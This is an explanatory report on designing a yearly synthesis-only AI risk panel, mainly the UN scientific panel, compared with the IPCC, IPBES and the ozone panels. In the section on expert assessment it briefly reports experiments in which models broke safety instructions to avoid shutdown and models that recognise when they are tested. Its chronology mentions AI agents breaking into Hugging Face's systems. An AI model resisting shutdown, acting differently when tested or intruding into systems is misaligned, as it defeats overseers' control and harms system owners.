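# Designing a yearly international AI risk assessment body that only synthesises existing research

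## What a panel that only reviews research does, and why AI got one

A synthesis-only panel is a body of experts that assesses existing research but does no experiments, tests or data collection of its own. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published climate science and reports on it to governments. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of this kind for artificial intelligence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). The main duty of its 40 members is to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. According to the panel's *FAQ*, they do this by "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

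A panel that only reviews research relies on measurements made by others. In July 2026, for example, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) told governments in its first report that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Researchers outside the panel had set tasks for AI models, estimated how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and worked out the task length that each model completes at a stated success rate (its time horizon). That is laboratory work, whether a university or a company does it, because it produces new observations.

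A testing institute also produces observations, but about particular products. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models, sometimes before their release and with access that the public lacks. It also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), below called the Safety Report, which is part of a separate series of reviews chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A regulator need not discover anything itself, but it can require companies to provide information. Under European Union law, for instance, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents. The UN panel can neither test a model nor order a company to hand over results. If nobody has studied a question, or if a company has studied it and kept the results private, the panel can only report that the evidence is missing.

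The General Assembly also asked for reports that are policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning that they inform governments' choices without telling them what to choose. The panel may write that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), but not that governments should ban these models. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. On languages and cultures that current AI systems leave out, the UN panel wrote that "proactive investment is needed", which is close to a recommendation.

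### From the question to the published report

Assessments of this sort follow similar steps, and the bodies that produce them differ mainly in who controls each step. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes how governments help set the questions at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. For the UN panel, the General Assembly set the broad scope, and the members choose the questions within it, including the subjects of their thematic briefs (short reports on one question, issued between the yearly ones).

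The next step is choosing the authors. More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them and the General Assembly appointed them, with no more than two of any nationality. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could bias them. The choice of authors matters because most readers cannot check the science themselves and will decide whether to believe the report partly by who wrote it.

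The panel gathers research up to a cut-off date, after which no new studies enter the report. This is difficult for AI because much of the important work appears in preprints and company documents that no journal has reviewed. Excluding this work would leave out much of the field, but including all of it would require the panel to do the peer review itself.

A panel is most useful at the next step, weighing the evidence. The UN panel's first report compares two findings on jobs. In the United States, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%. Danish data show effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from who the researchers counted, because the American figure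 covers only young workers in exposed jobs and the panel gives no such age limit for the Danish one. A reader can't tell from the two numbers alone, so weighing them means reading both studies and checking whether they measure the same thing.

The panel then writes up those judgements. Some panels use calibrated language, a set of fixed words for stated degrees of confidence or probability, so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. Outside experts, and in some bodies governments too, review the draft and comment on it. At the IPCC, governments must then agree to every sentence of a report's summary, a procedure known as line-by-line approval. The UN panel has no such procedure, and its findings need no approval from the UN. Its members are collectively responsible for the text, on the understanding that they broadly agree with it but don't each have to endorse every point.

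The UN panel has to finish its report in time to present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all countries. The meeting is not postponed if a chapter is late. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July, 120 days later. Oweke says an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle takes three, and that this gives reviewers time to go through the drafts thoroughly.

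### Fixed rules or expert judgement

There are two quite different ways to review research, and people often confuse them. Suppose an education ministry wants to know whether AI tutoring raises exam scores. Before starting a *systematic review*, reviewers write down which databases they will search, which search terms they will use, and which studies will qualify (say, randomised trials that lasted at least one school term). They check every search result against those rules, usually with two people working separately, and record each qualifying study's weaknesses and the size of the effect it found.

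If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers can combine their results. In the simplest method, a study with result $y_i$ and standard error $s_i$ (a measure of how much chance could have moved the result) gets the weight $w_i = 1/s_i^2$, and the combined estimate is $\sum w_i y_i / \sum w_i$. A study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. Anyone who follows the same protocol should arrive at nearly the same studies and estimate, so it is hard for a reviewer to drop an inconvenient trial without anyone noticing.

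Now suppose the question is whether people could lose control of AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. The evidence includes laboratory experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, findings that some models can recognise when someone is testing them, a few real incidents, and arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. No inclusion rule could turn this evidence into a set of comparable studies, and it has no common unit for averaging. In an *expert assessment*, experts weigh many kinds of evidence and use their judgement to answer such questions. The IPCC, the Safety Report and the UN panel all work this way.

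Readers cannot repeat an expert panel's judgement to check it, and another forty equally good experts might have reached different conclusions. Outside review, calibrated language and an honest record of where the experts disagreed all help, but they don't make an expert assessment repeatable in the way that a systematic review is. A panel can, however, use a systematic review for any narrow question that has one and rely on its own judgement for the rest.

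Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, told reporters that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule filters conclusions, whereas a systematic review filters studies. It protects the panel from embarrassment but makes it harder to include the newest results, on which scientists have had the least time to agree.

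### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The usual test of whether such a body is any good comes from research on environmental advice. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that decision makers will use information only if it is salient, credible and legitimate. The group made the same case in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

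Credibility is whether people see the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Relevance (the original term is salience) is whether the information bears on a choice somebody faces and reaches them in time. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Legitimacy is whether those affected regard the process as fair, including who took part, whose concerns counted and who decided. Each of these depends on the audience, so a report can be credible to hydrologists but not to the landowners whose wells they measured.

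Cash and colleagues argue that a serious shortfall in any one of these is enough to make an assessment fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a scientific effort intended for the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention, but they largely ignored it because it did not address their questions. The early IPCC focused on credibility, and participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were involved.

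Other fields have adopted the framework. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses a version of it for health advice, and *From regional climate models to usable information* restates it for climate modelling: information is usable if it is salient, credible and legitimate enough. The framework's weakness is that it doesn't define "enough". Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but not where they are, and they admit they found no formula for balancing the three qualities. After a failure one can nearly always find some quality that fell short, so the framework is better at diagnosing failures than predicting them. Its evidence base is respectable (more than 30 case studies, by the count in *Volcano alert level systems*), but the original case research in the 2002 paper covers water, crops, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. In none of those did a handful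 of companies own both the thing under study and much of the data about it.

Credibility and legitimacy can support each other. Including scientists from developing countries, for example, may add missing knowledge and make the process fairer. But the two can also conflict, as they did in the negotiations over the UN panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, with some say over its administration and a larger role in nominating experts. According to Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI and so is describing his own side's case, governments of the global North opposed any channel for government influence. Governments that help pick the experts have more reason to accept their report as fair, but scientists who know this have more reason to suspect its contents. The rule would therefore have raised the panel's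 legitimacy with governments and lowered its credibility with scientists, however it was worded.

### Why governments wanted a shared account of AI

The case for a panel on AI starts from what the UN panel calls the evidence dilemma: acting early means relying on thin evidence, but waiting for firm evidence may mean acting too late. Researchers need months to design, run and publish a study, and a panel needs more months to review it. Meanwhile, models keep improving. According to the UN panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions built to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. At that pace, a study of the limits of the best model in early 2025 would have been out of date before most journals had finished reviewing it.

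The dilemma is more serious for some risks than for others. If AI tutors turn out to be useless, a ministry can stop paying for them and will have lost little by waiting. Where the harm would be large, quick and hard to undo, waiting is risky. But the same reasoning could justify action on almost any frightening possibility, and governments that act on thin evidence may ban something useful or guard against the wrong danger. A synthesis-only panel can tell every government how much evidence there is, but not how much is enough, since that depends on how a government weighs the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of waiting too long. The panel also adds its own delay to evidence that already arrives late.

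The other argument for a panel is that governments know less about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, than the companies that build them. Those companies are almost entirely in the United States and China. The UN panel counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, so the two countries account for about 88%. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, and they largely design the safety tests for their own products. Government experts mostly see the test data that the developers choose to share.

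Most other countries therefore learn about these systems second-hand. The panel writes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries raised AI in their September 2026 General Assembly speeches, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. The means to act on that concern are scarcer. In Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

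All of these governments receive the same UN report at the same time, so a ministry with no AI specialists can at least start a negotiation from the same text as one with hundreds. The report does not let that ministry inspect a model, however, and the panel itself notes that the available research on the effects of AI concentrates on high-income, English-language settings. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, against.

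### Chronology

- November 2023: Britain hosts the Bletchley summit on AI safety, which leads to the expert group behind the Safety Report, according to Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published*.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which includes a commitment to create a scientific panel on AI.
- January 2025: Bengio's group publishes the first full Safety Report.
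- 26 August 2025: the General Assembly creates the UN panel by resolution 79/325.
- October and November 2025: the Safety Report team issues two shorter Key Updates, because one report a year had proved too slow, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).
- February 2026: the second full Safety Report appears, and the UN panel's members begin a three-year term.
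- July 2026: the UN panel releases its Preliminary Report and promises a first comprehensive one for 2027; the Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- September to November 2026: the UN panel publishes its first thematic brief, on AI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face; at a summit in Barbados the Secretary-General calls for talks on a common framework for AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

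## The climate and biodiversity panels: slow reviews that governments approve

The "panel" in the IPCC's name is a panel of governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. It has 195 member countries, whose delegates meet about twice a year to decide what it will write and when. In each assessment cycle, volunteer scientists write three large volumes and then a shorter synthesis report. The volumes cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and mitigation, meaning ways to limit it. A cycle can also include special reports on single subjects.

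The Sixth Assessment began in October 2015 and ended with its synthesis report in March 2023. Its physical-science volume, published in August 2021, is a good one to follow from start to finish because the IPCC has released figures for most stages.

### One volume from outline to approval

Under the rulebook of the IPCC (2013), a meeting of experts drafts an outline, and the member governments then settle the report's scope, outline, schedule and budget. The IPCC's elected officers (its Bureau) choose authors only after that. In March 2025, for example, the IPCC announced that governments had agreed the outlines of all three volumes of the Seventh Assessment, and that nominations of authors would follow. A government therefore has a good chance to get a subject included or excluded before anyone starts reviewing the research.

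For the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment, nominations closed on 27 October 2017 and the Bureau members chose the teams three months later. According to the IPCC, 234 experts from 64 countries served. They included 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors, whose job is to make sure the authors consider every substantive comment. About 41% came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition. Governments influence the pool of candidates but don't control the choice, because observer organisations also submit lists and Bureau members can pick people they know from their publications.

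The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research, but they can use other material if they justify it and let reviewers see it. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review the second draft together for at least another eight weeks, with each government sending a single set of comments. Finally, governments comment in writing on the last draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front that is the part most officials will read.

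The IPCC counted 23,462 comments on the first draft of the physical-science volume, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the last round, or nearly 400 for each lead or coordinating lead author. The comments came from 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments, so about three-quarters of the member governments sent none. After a report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with a difficult objection.

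The volume draws on more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January 2021, the IPCC's cut-off date for literature. Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counted 13,487 different references in the finished text. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the citations estimated that only about 11 of those were in a language other than English, although some authors said that their teams had looked at more. The IPCC released the volume on 9 August 2021, when even the newest evidence in it was six months old. Its successor will not appear before the spring of 2028.

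At the last stage, governments *accept* the chapters, which means they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it line by line. The cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". Governments *approve* the summary sentence by sentence, with the scientists present to check each change against the chapters. Apart from small edits, the authors may then change the chapters only where needed to match the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing. The approval session for the physical-science volume ran online from 26 July to 6 August 2021.

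### Calibrated language

The rulebook also calls for calibrated language, based mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. The IPCC set out the scales in a 2010 guidance note, and the Fifth and Sixth Assessments used them.

An author team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine boxes, from limited evidence and low agreement in one corner to robust evidence and high agreement in the opposite corner. A finding can also have high agreement but limited evidence, for instance if only three studies exist and all point the same way.

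The team then uses the grid to choose a level of confidence, which can be very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula turns a box in the grid into a level, so the team has to use its judgement. "High confidence" means that the team considers the finding well founded. It does not stand for a probability, such as an 80% chance that the finding is true.

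If the evidence is good enough to support numbers, the team can add a likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

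The ranges overlap on purpose. Something virtually certain is also likely, and authors should choose the strongest term that the evidence supports.

The physical-science volume uses both scales for its finding on climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The finding draws on the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming that instruments have recorded since the nineteenth century, and traces of much older climates. These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses but point to broadly the same values, which puts the finding near the corner of the grid with robust evidence and high agreement. The volume therefore gives its best estimate of 3°C with high confidence. Probabilities could also be worked out, so it gives a *likely* range of 2.5°C to 4°C, meaning that the true value has at least a 66% chance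 of lying inside it.

They also gave a *very likely* range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end, because the evidence rules out a very low sensitivity more firmly than a very high one. A government planning for bad outcomes needs to know that, and a single label for the whole range would have hidden it. The previous assessment, eight years earlier, had put the likely range at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, so a reader who knows the scale can also see how much the science had narrowed the answer.

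One weakness of the system is that readers don't always understand the words as intended. When Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports, many read "very likely" as well below 90%, even when they had the official table. They did better when the numbers appeared next to the words. The term "calibrated" is also slightly generous. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how often it rained. Most IPCC findings concern one planet and one century, so although the labels are consistent with each other, nobody can yet check most of them against outcomes.

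### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In 2007 the impacts volume of the Fourth Assessment gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. No study supported this. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which relied on remarks by one glaciologist. Many of the glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast.

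The claim was in a chapter on Asia and not in the summary that governments approve. Line-by-line approval does not necessarily deserve credit for keeping it out, because a summary leaves out most of what is in the chapters anyway. Expert and government review should have caught the claim. Reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but the authors did not deal with their comments properly.

The IPCC withdrew the date in January 2010, almost three years after publication. According to IISD's summary of its statement, the IPCC said that no assessment could be completely free of errors and described its safeguards, including two rounds of independently monitored review. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures.

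The Council reported that August. Besides the unanswered review comments, it criticised the use of calibrated language. Some authors had claimed high confidence for statements that had little evidence or were too vague to refute. The Council recommended stronger review editors, clearer handling of sources that were not peer-reviewed, a policy on conflicts of interest, and an executive committee that could act between the governments' meetings.

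Governments then had to agree to the reforms. At Kampala, the IPCC (2011) made decisions on the review process and the conduct of approval sessions, and revised its rulebook. The IPCC (2012) announced that its June 2012 meeting had completed the reforms with decisions on management and conflicts of interest. The rulebook now has one annex on how authors may use literature and another on how to investigate and correct a suspected error. The last reform came five years after the false date appeared. A yearly report would have given the authors two chances to correct the date before 2010, but it would also have given reviewers less time to notice it.

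### What government approval buys

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments find it hard to dispute a text they have agreed to. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, says IPCC reviews carry weight because hundreds of international experts write them and every member state approves them. Governments then use the text in planning, and international courts have cited it. dpa-AFX's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* describes an approved summary as a factual basis that all governments recognise.

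There is some evidence that this happens in negotiations. In 2023 countries completed the first "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* that IPCC authors took part in the discussions and pushed back on countries' arguments, and that this anchored the conclusion that the world had not done enough. Hare wants the next reports published in time for the second stocktake, so he has a reason to stress how much the last ones mattered, but approval is meant to have the effect he describes.

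Governments can approve a panel's findings and later withdraw their support, and agreeing to a finding is much easier than acting on it. The United States, which had been the IPCC's biggest funder, joined the consensus on the summaries of the Sixth Assessment and then quit the panel in January 2026.

The main argument against approval is that governments will weaken findings they don't like. When governments approved the synthesis report in March 2023, according to Quartz, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish suggestion to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. China tried to remove a finding about how fast emissions must fall from the text, though it accepted the same figures in a chart. These reports describe what delegates attempted, and such attempts often fail. In Berlin in April 2014, however, governments did remove charts from the summary of the mitigation volume. The charts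 grouped countries' emissions by national income, which had implications for who should cut emissions most. They stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) compared the wording of summaries at successive stages and found that government review and approval generally made them longer. So the typical damage is probably a missing chart, or a true sentence with so many qualifications that a busy reader misses the point, rather than a false sentence.

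Approval also gives more say to governments that can afford to send delegates and keep them there until the end, though the procedure is meant to include every government. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) reports that over 650 people from 135 countries registered for the synthesis session, which leaves about 60 member countries without a delegate. The session ran two days over. A 2025 meeting in Hangzhou overran by 30 hours, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that small delegations had gone home before the final decisions.

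The approval session adds little delay. The physical-science volume took three and a half years from the choice of authors to publication, and governments spent 12 days of that approving the summary. Removing line-by-line approval and the written round that prepares for it would have saved a few months at most. Governments cause more delay through their control of the schedule.

### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment

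The seventh cycle began in July 2023. In each of the six earlier cycles, governments agreed a timetable for the reports within two years. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, told Reuters that this typically took "a matter of minutes". This time governments failed to agree at six in-person meetings in a row. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks at the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

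The quarrel is about the second global stocktake, which ends at a UN climate summit in November 2028. One group of countries, including many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries, wants all three volumes out by then. India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China are among those that want more time. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables that were left on the table at Addis Ababa:

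| Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

The countries that want more time say that a fast schedule shuts out poorer countries. Their researchers take longer to get work into journals, so an early cut-off date excludes more of it, and their ministries have fewer people to review three long drafts at once. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, made this case in an article that Carbon Brief quotes. The last physical-science volume cited almost no non-English sources, which suggests that the worry about whose research counts is justified. Saint Kitts and Nevis, however, argued that the schedule was not rushed, because this cycle includes fewer special reports than the last.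 The group chairs said they had made the reviews overlap on purpose, so that experts could see two drafts together.

The table gives some reason to doubt that workload explains everything. The IPCC chose the new authors in August 2025. A physical-science volume in May 2028 would give them 33 months, against 42 for the same volume last time (when the pandemic slowed the work). Three of the four proposals set that date and the fourth allows a month less, even though this is the tightest schedule of the three volumes. The proposals differ much more on the impacts and mitigation volumes, by as much as nine or ten months, and those volumes bear most directly on who should pay and who should cut emissions. Kari de Pryck, a lecturer at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate, and she seems right on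 both points.

Under the slowest proposal, the mitigation volume would come out ten months later than under the fastest. Governments have failed to choose between such dates for nearly three years. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports that they also failed to agree on a budget there, which left the IPCC short of money for the rest of the cycle.

Governments agreed a 2027 budget at a resumed online session that ended on 4 December 2026, but Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026. Vautard called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" and said the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

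None of this required anyone to dispute a scientific finding. Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a few governments can delay a report past the decision it was meant to inform by not agreeing on a publication date. The UN panel has no government plenary, so governments cannot delay its reports this way.

### How fast the IPCC can answer one question

The IPCC can move faster when governments want an answer. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they asked it for a special report, due in 2018, on what warming of 1.5°C would mean. The IPCC accepted in April 2016 and agreed an outline that October. It stopped accepting new literature on 15 May 2018 and published the report on 8 October 2018, after both rounds of review and a line-by-line approval.

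That is 34 months from request to publication, and less than five months from the cut-off. This is probably close to the fastest the full procedure can go, because it was a single report and governments had framed the question themselves and all accepted the deadline. The rules require six weeks of expert review, eight weeks of joint review and eight weeks for the last government comments, a total of 22 weeks unless governments agree to shorten them. The UN panel produced its whole first report in about 17 weeks.

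The IPCC also has a quicker product, the technical paper. Experts and governments have at least four weeks to comment on a draft, governments then have at least four more, and the authors finish the text with the Bureau acting as an editorial board. No plenary approves it. A technical paper can use only material that is already in IPCC reports, so it can explain an existing finding to a government that asks but cannot cover anything that has happened since the last cut-off.

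### Where the biodiversity platform differs

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, copied much of this. Its member governments meet in a plenary, review drafts and approve summaries line by line. As Oweke notes for the Council on Foreign Relations, the plenary also sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on how experts prepare reports. Governments, environmental treaty bodies and others send in requests, and the plenary picks subjects from them, such as pollinators or invasive species. Each subject gets its own assessment, rather than a place in a fixed set of volumes rewritten every cycle. Narrower subjects can go through a fast track. A group of 25 scientists, five from each UN region, oversees the work and selects the authors.

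IPBES also accepts a wider range of evidence. Its authors must consider what Indigenous peoples and local communities know about the places they live in, much of which no journal has published, and IPBES has developed separate procedures for gathering and checking this knowledge. Its confidence scale is simpler than the IPCC's, with four categories instead of nine, so ministers can learn it quickly. A finding is "well established" if there is plenty of good evidence and it agrees, "established but incomplete" if the few existing studies agree, "unresolved" if there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts, and "inconclusive" if there is little evidence and little agreement. The difference between the last two is useful because more studies of the same kind may settle an inconclusive question but often won't settle an unresolved one.

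## Yearly and continuous reviews in ozone, climate data and medicine

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has three expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel reviews research on the atmosphere, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of ozone loss on health and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) identifies substitutes and their costs. Each panel writes a large assessment about every four years, and TEAP also reports every year.

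### The ozone panels

The 2026 science assessment was scheduled to take just under two years, compared with three and a half for the IPCC's last physical-science volume. According to the timetable published by NOAA (the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration), author teams formed in January and February 2025, and the full report was due on 31 December 2026. Outside experts still review two drafts. Every cited paper must have been accepted by a journal by 1 June 2026, and the executive summary was due that September, so governments would have the main findings about four months after the cut-off and the full text after seven.

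Scientists agree on the executive summary themselves, without line-by-line approval by governments. For 2026 they did this at a week-long meeting in Geneva in July. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) adds that if an important issue comes up between assessments, the panel's co-chairs take it to the treaty's meetings.

TEAP does its work at the request of the parties (the countries that have joined the treaty). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) keeps a table of these requests, which has 23 entries for 2026. Some are standing requests, such as the yearly update on technical progress, which dates from 1992. Others are single questions, such as how much halon (a fire-fighting chemical) is still available for aircraft, and how much money the fund that helps developing countries comply will need for 2027 to 2029.

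TEAP must cover some subjects in its yearly report only under certain conditions. For example, it covers laboratory uses of ozone-depleting chemicals in its four-yearly report, and must include them in the yearly one only if "new compelling information" appears. This means it doesn't have to write a chapter on them in years when nothing has happened.

Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", but it does make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them. For example, when a country applies to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that the treaty has phased out for most purposes, TEAP checks the application against criteria that the parties have agreed and recommends an answer, and the parties decide. This advice is more specific than any the IPCC gives, and TEAP can give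 it without taking sides because the parties have already settled the goal and the criteria. According to UNEP, the parties adopted the first version of TEAP's terms of reference in 1989 and the current one in 2012.

### How a monitoring network found the missing CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mostly to make insulating foam. The treaty required countries to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam would go on leaking the gas for decades, but a little less each year, so the ozone assessments projected that the amount of CFC-11 in the air would fall faster and faster.

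The fall in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported measurements from NOAA's worldwide network of air-sampling stations. The concentration dropped by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

A simple sum turns these measurements into emissions. The concentration $C$ changes by whatever people emit, less what the atmosphere destroys, so

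$$E = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta t} + \frac{C}{\tau}$$

where $E$ is emissions and $\tau$ is the average lifetime of the gas, which the study took to be 57.5 years. In the earlier period $C$ was about 247 parts per trillion. The atmosphere was then destroying about 4.3 a year, and since the concentration fell by only 2.1, people must have been emitting about 2.2. In the later period $C$ was about 230, destruction was about 4.0 and the fall was 1.0, so emissions were about 3.0. The study's own model is more detailed and averages over slightly different years. It gives 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

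The slower decline alone would not prove that anyone was making new CFC-11, because a change in air circulation high in the atmosphere could also cause it. Montzka and colleagues ran simulations and found that circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, which happens when emissions rise in the north, where most industry is. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air from eastern Asia began to carry extra CFC-11 together with other industrial gases, a pattern that was absent before 2012. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause because the share of the stored gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, so the remaining explanation was unreported production.

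Other researchers later used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their old level. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), the next science assessment said that the gas had come mainly from factories in northeastern China and that the ozone layer was again on course to recover.

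The panels could not have found this by reading the literature. Reports under the treaty showed almost no production, and the published projections relied on those reports. The literature did contain a clue, because the concentration was expected to fall faster after 2002 and did not, and the 2010 and 2014 assessments included the measured rate. But that mismatch had several possible explanations, and choosing between them required new measurements. Those also took time. Emissions rose after 2012, and the paper came out in May 2018.

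The ozone panel takes no measurements itself, but some of its authors do in their day jobs, and they know which numbers look odd. For example, Stephen Montzka, who led the study, had also led a chapter of the 2010 assessment.

The same problem has come up again with HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants and a strong greenhouse gas. UNEP's table for 2026 includes a request for TEAP and the science panel to analyse why the emissions countries report differ from those researchers derive from atmospheric measurements. A panel that only reviews research is well suited to this job because it can compare the two sets of figures and say where they differ, provided someone independent has collected the second set.

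The ozone panels are fast because their question is narrow. A treaty lists the chemicals, and the parties want to know how much of each is left and what could replace it. Governments haven't agreed on a list of dangerous AI systems or a goal for them, so an AI panel has to cover everything from jobs to weapons. It could still take written questions, as TEAP does.

AI also has no equivalent of the atmosphere as a shared source of evidence. CFC-11 from any factory mixes into the air everywhere, so scientists can use measurements from a station in Hawaii to check what a government reports. Outside researchers can test an AI model only if the company gives them access, so they can't test one that the company uses only internally.

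### Updating the IPCC's numbers every year

Climate scientists have found a way to get yearly figures without a yearly IPCC report. In 2023 a group of them, many of whom had worked on the Sixth Assessment, started a series of papers that recalculate some of its main numbers with new data. The fourth is by Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. It has more than 70 authors, including both scientists who co-chaired the IPCC's last physical-science volume, and it tracks twelve sets of indicators. These are some of them:

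| Indicator | IPCC, Sixth Assessment | 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 410.1 parts per million (2019) | 425.6 (2025) |
| Observed warming since 1850–1900, ten-year average | 1.09°C (2011–2020) | 1.26°C (2016–2025) |
| Warming caused by humans, single year | 1.0°C (2017) | 1.37°C (2025) |
| Earth's energy imbalance (heat gained minus heat lost) | 0.79 watts per square metre (2006–2018) | 1.12 (2013–2025) |
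| Sea-level rise since 1901 | 202 mm (to 2018) | 230 mm (to 2025) |
| Carbon dioxide that people can still emit for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C | 500 billion tonnes (from 2020) | 130 billion tonnes (from 2026) |

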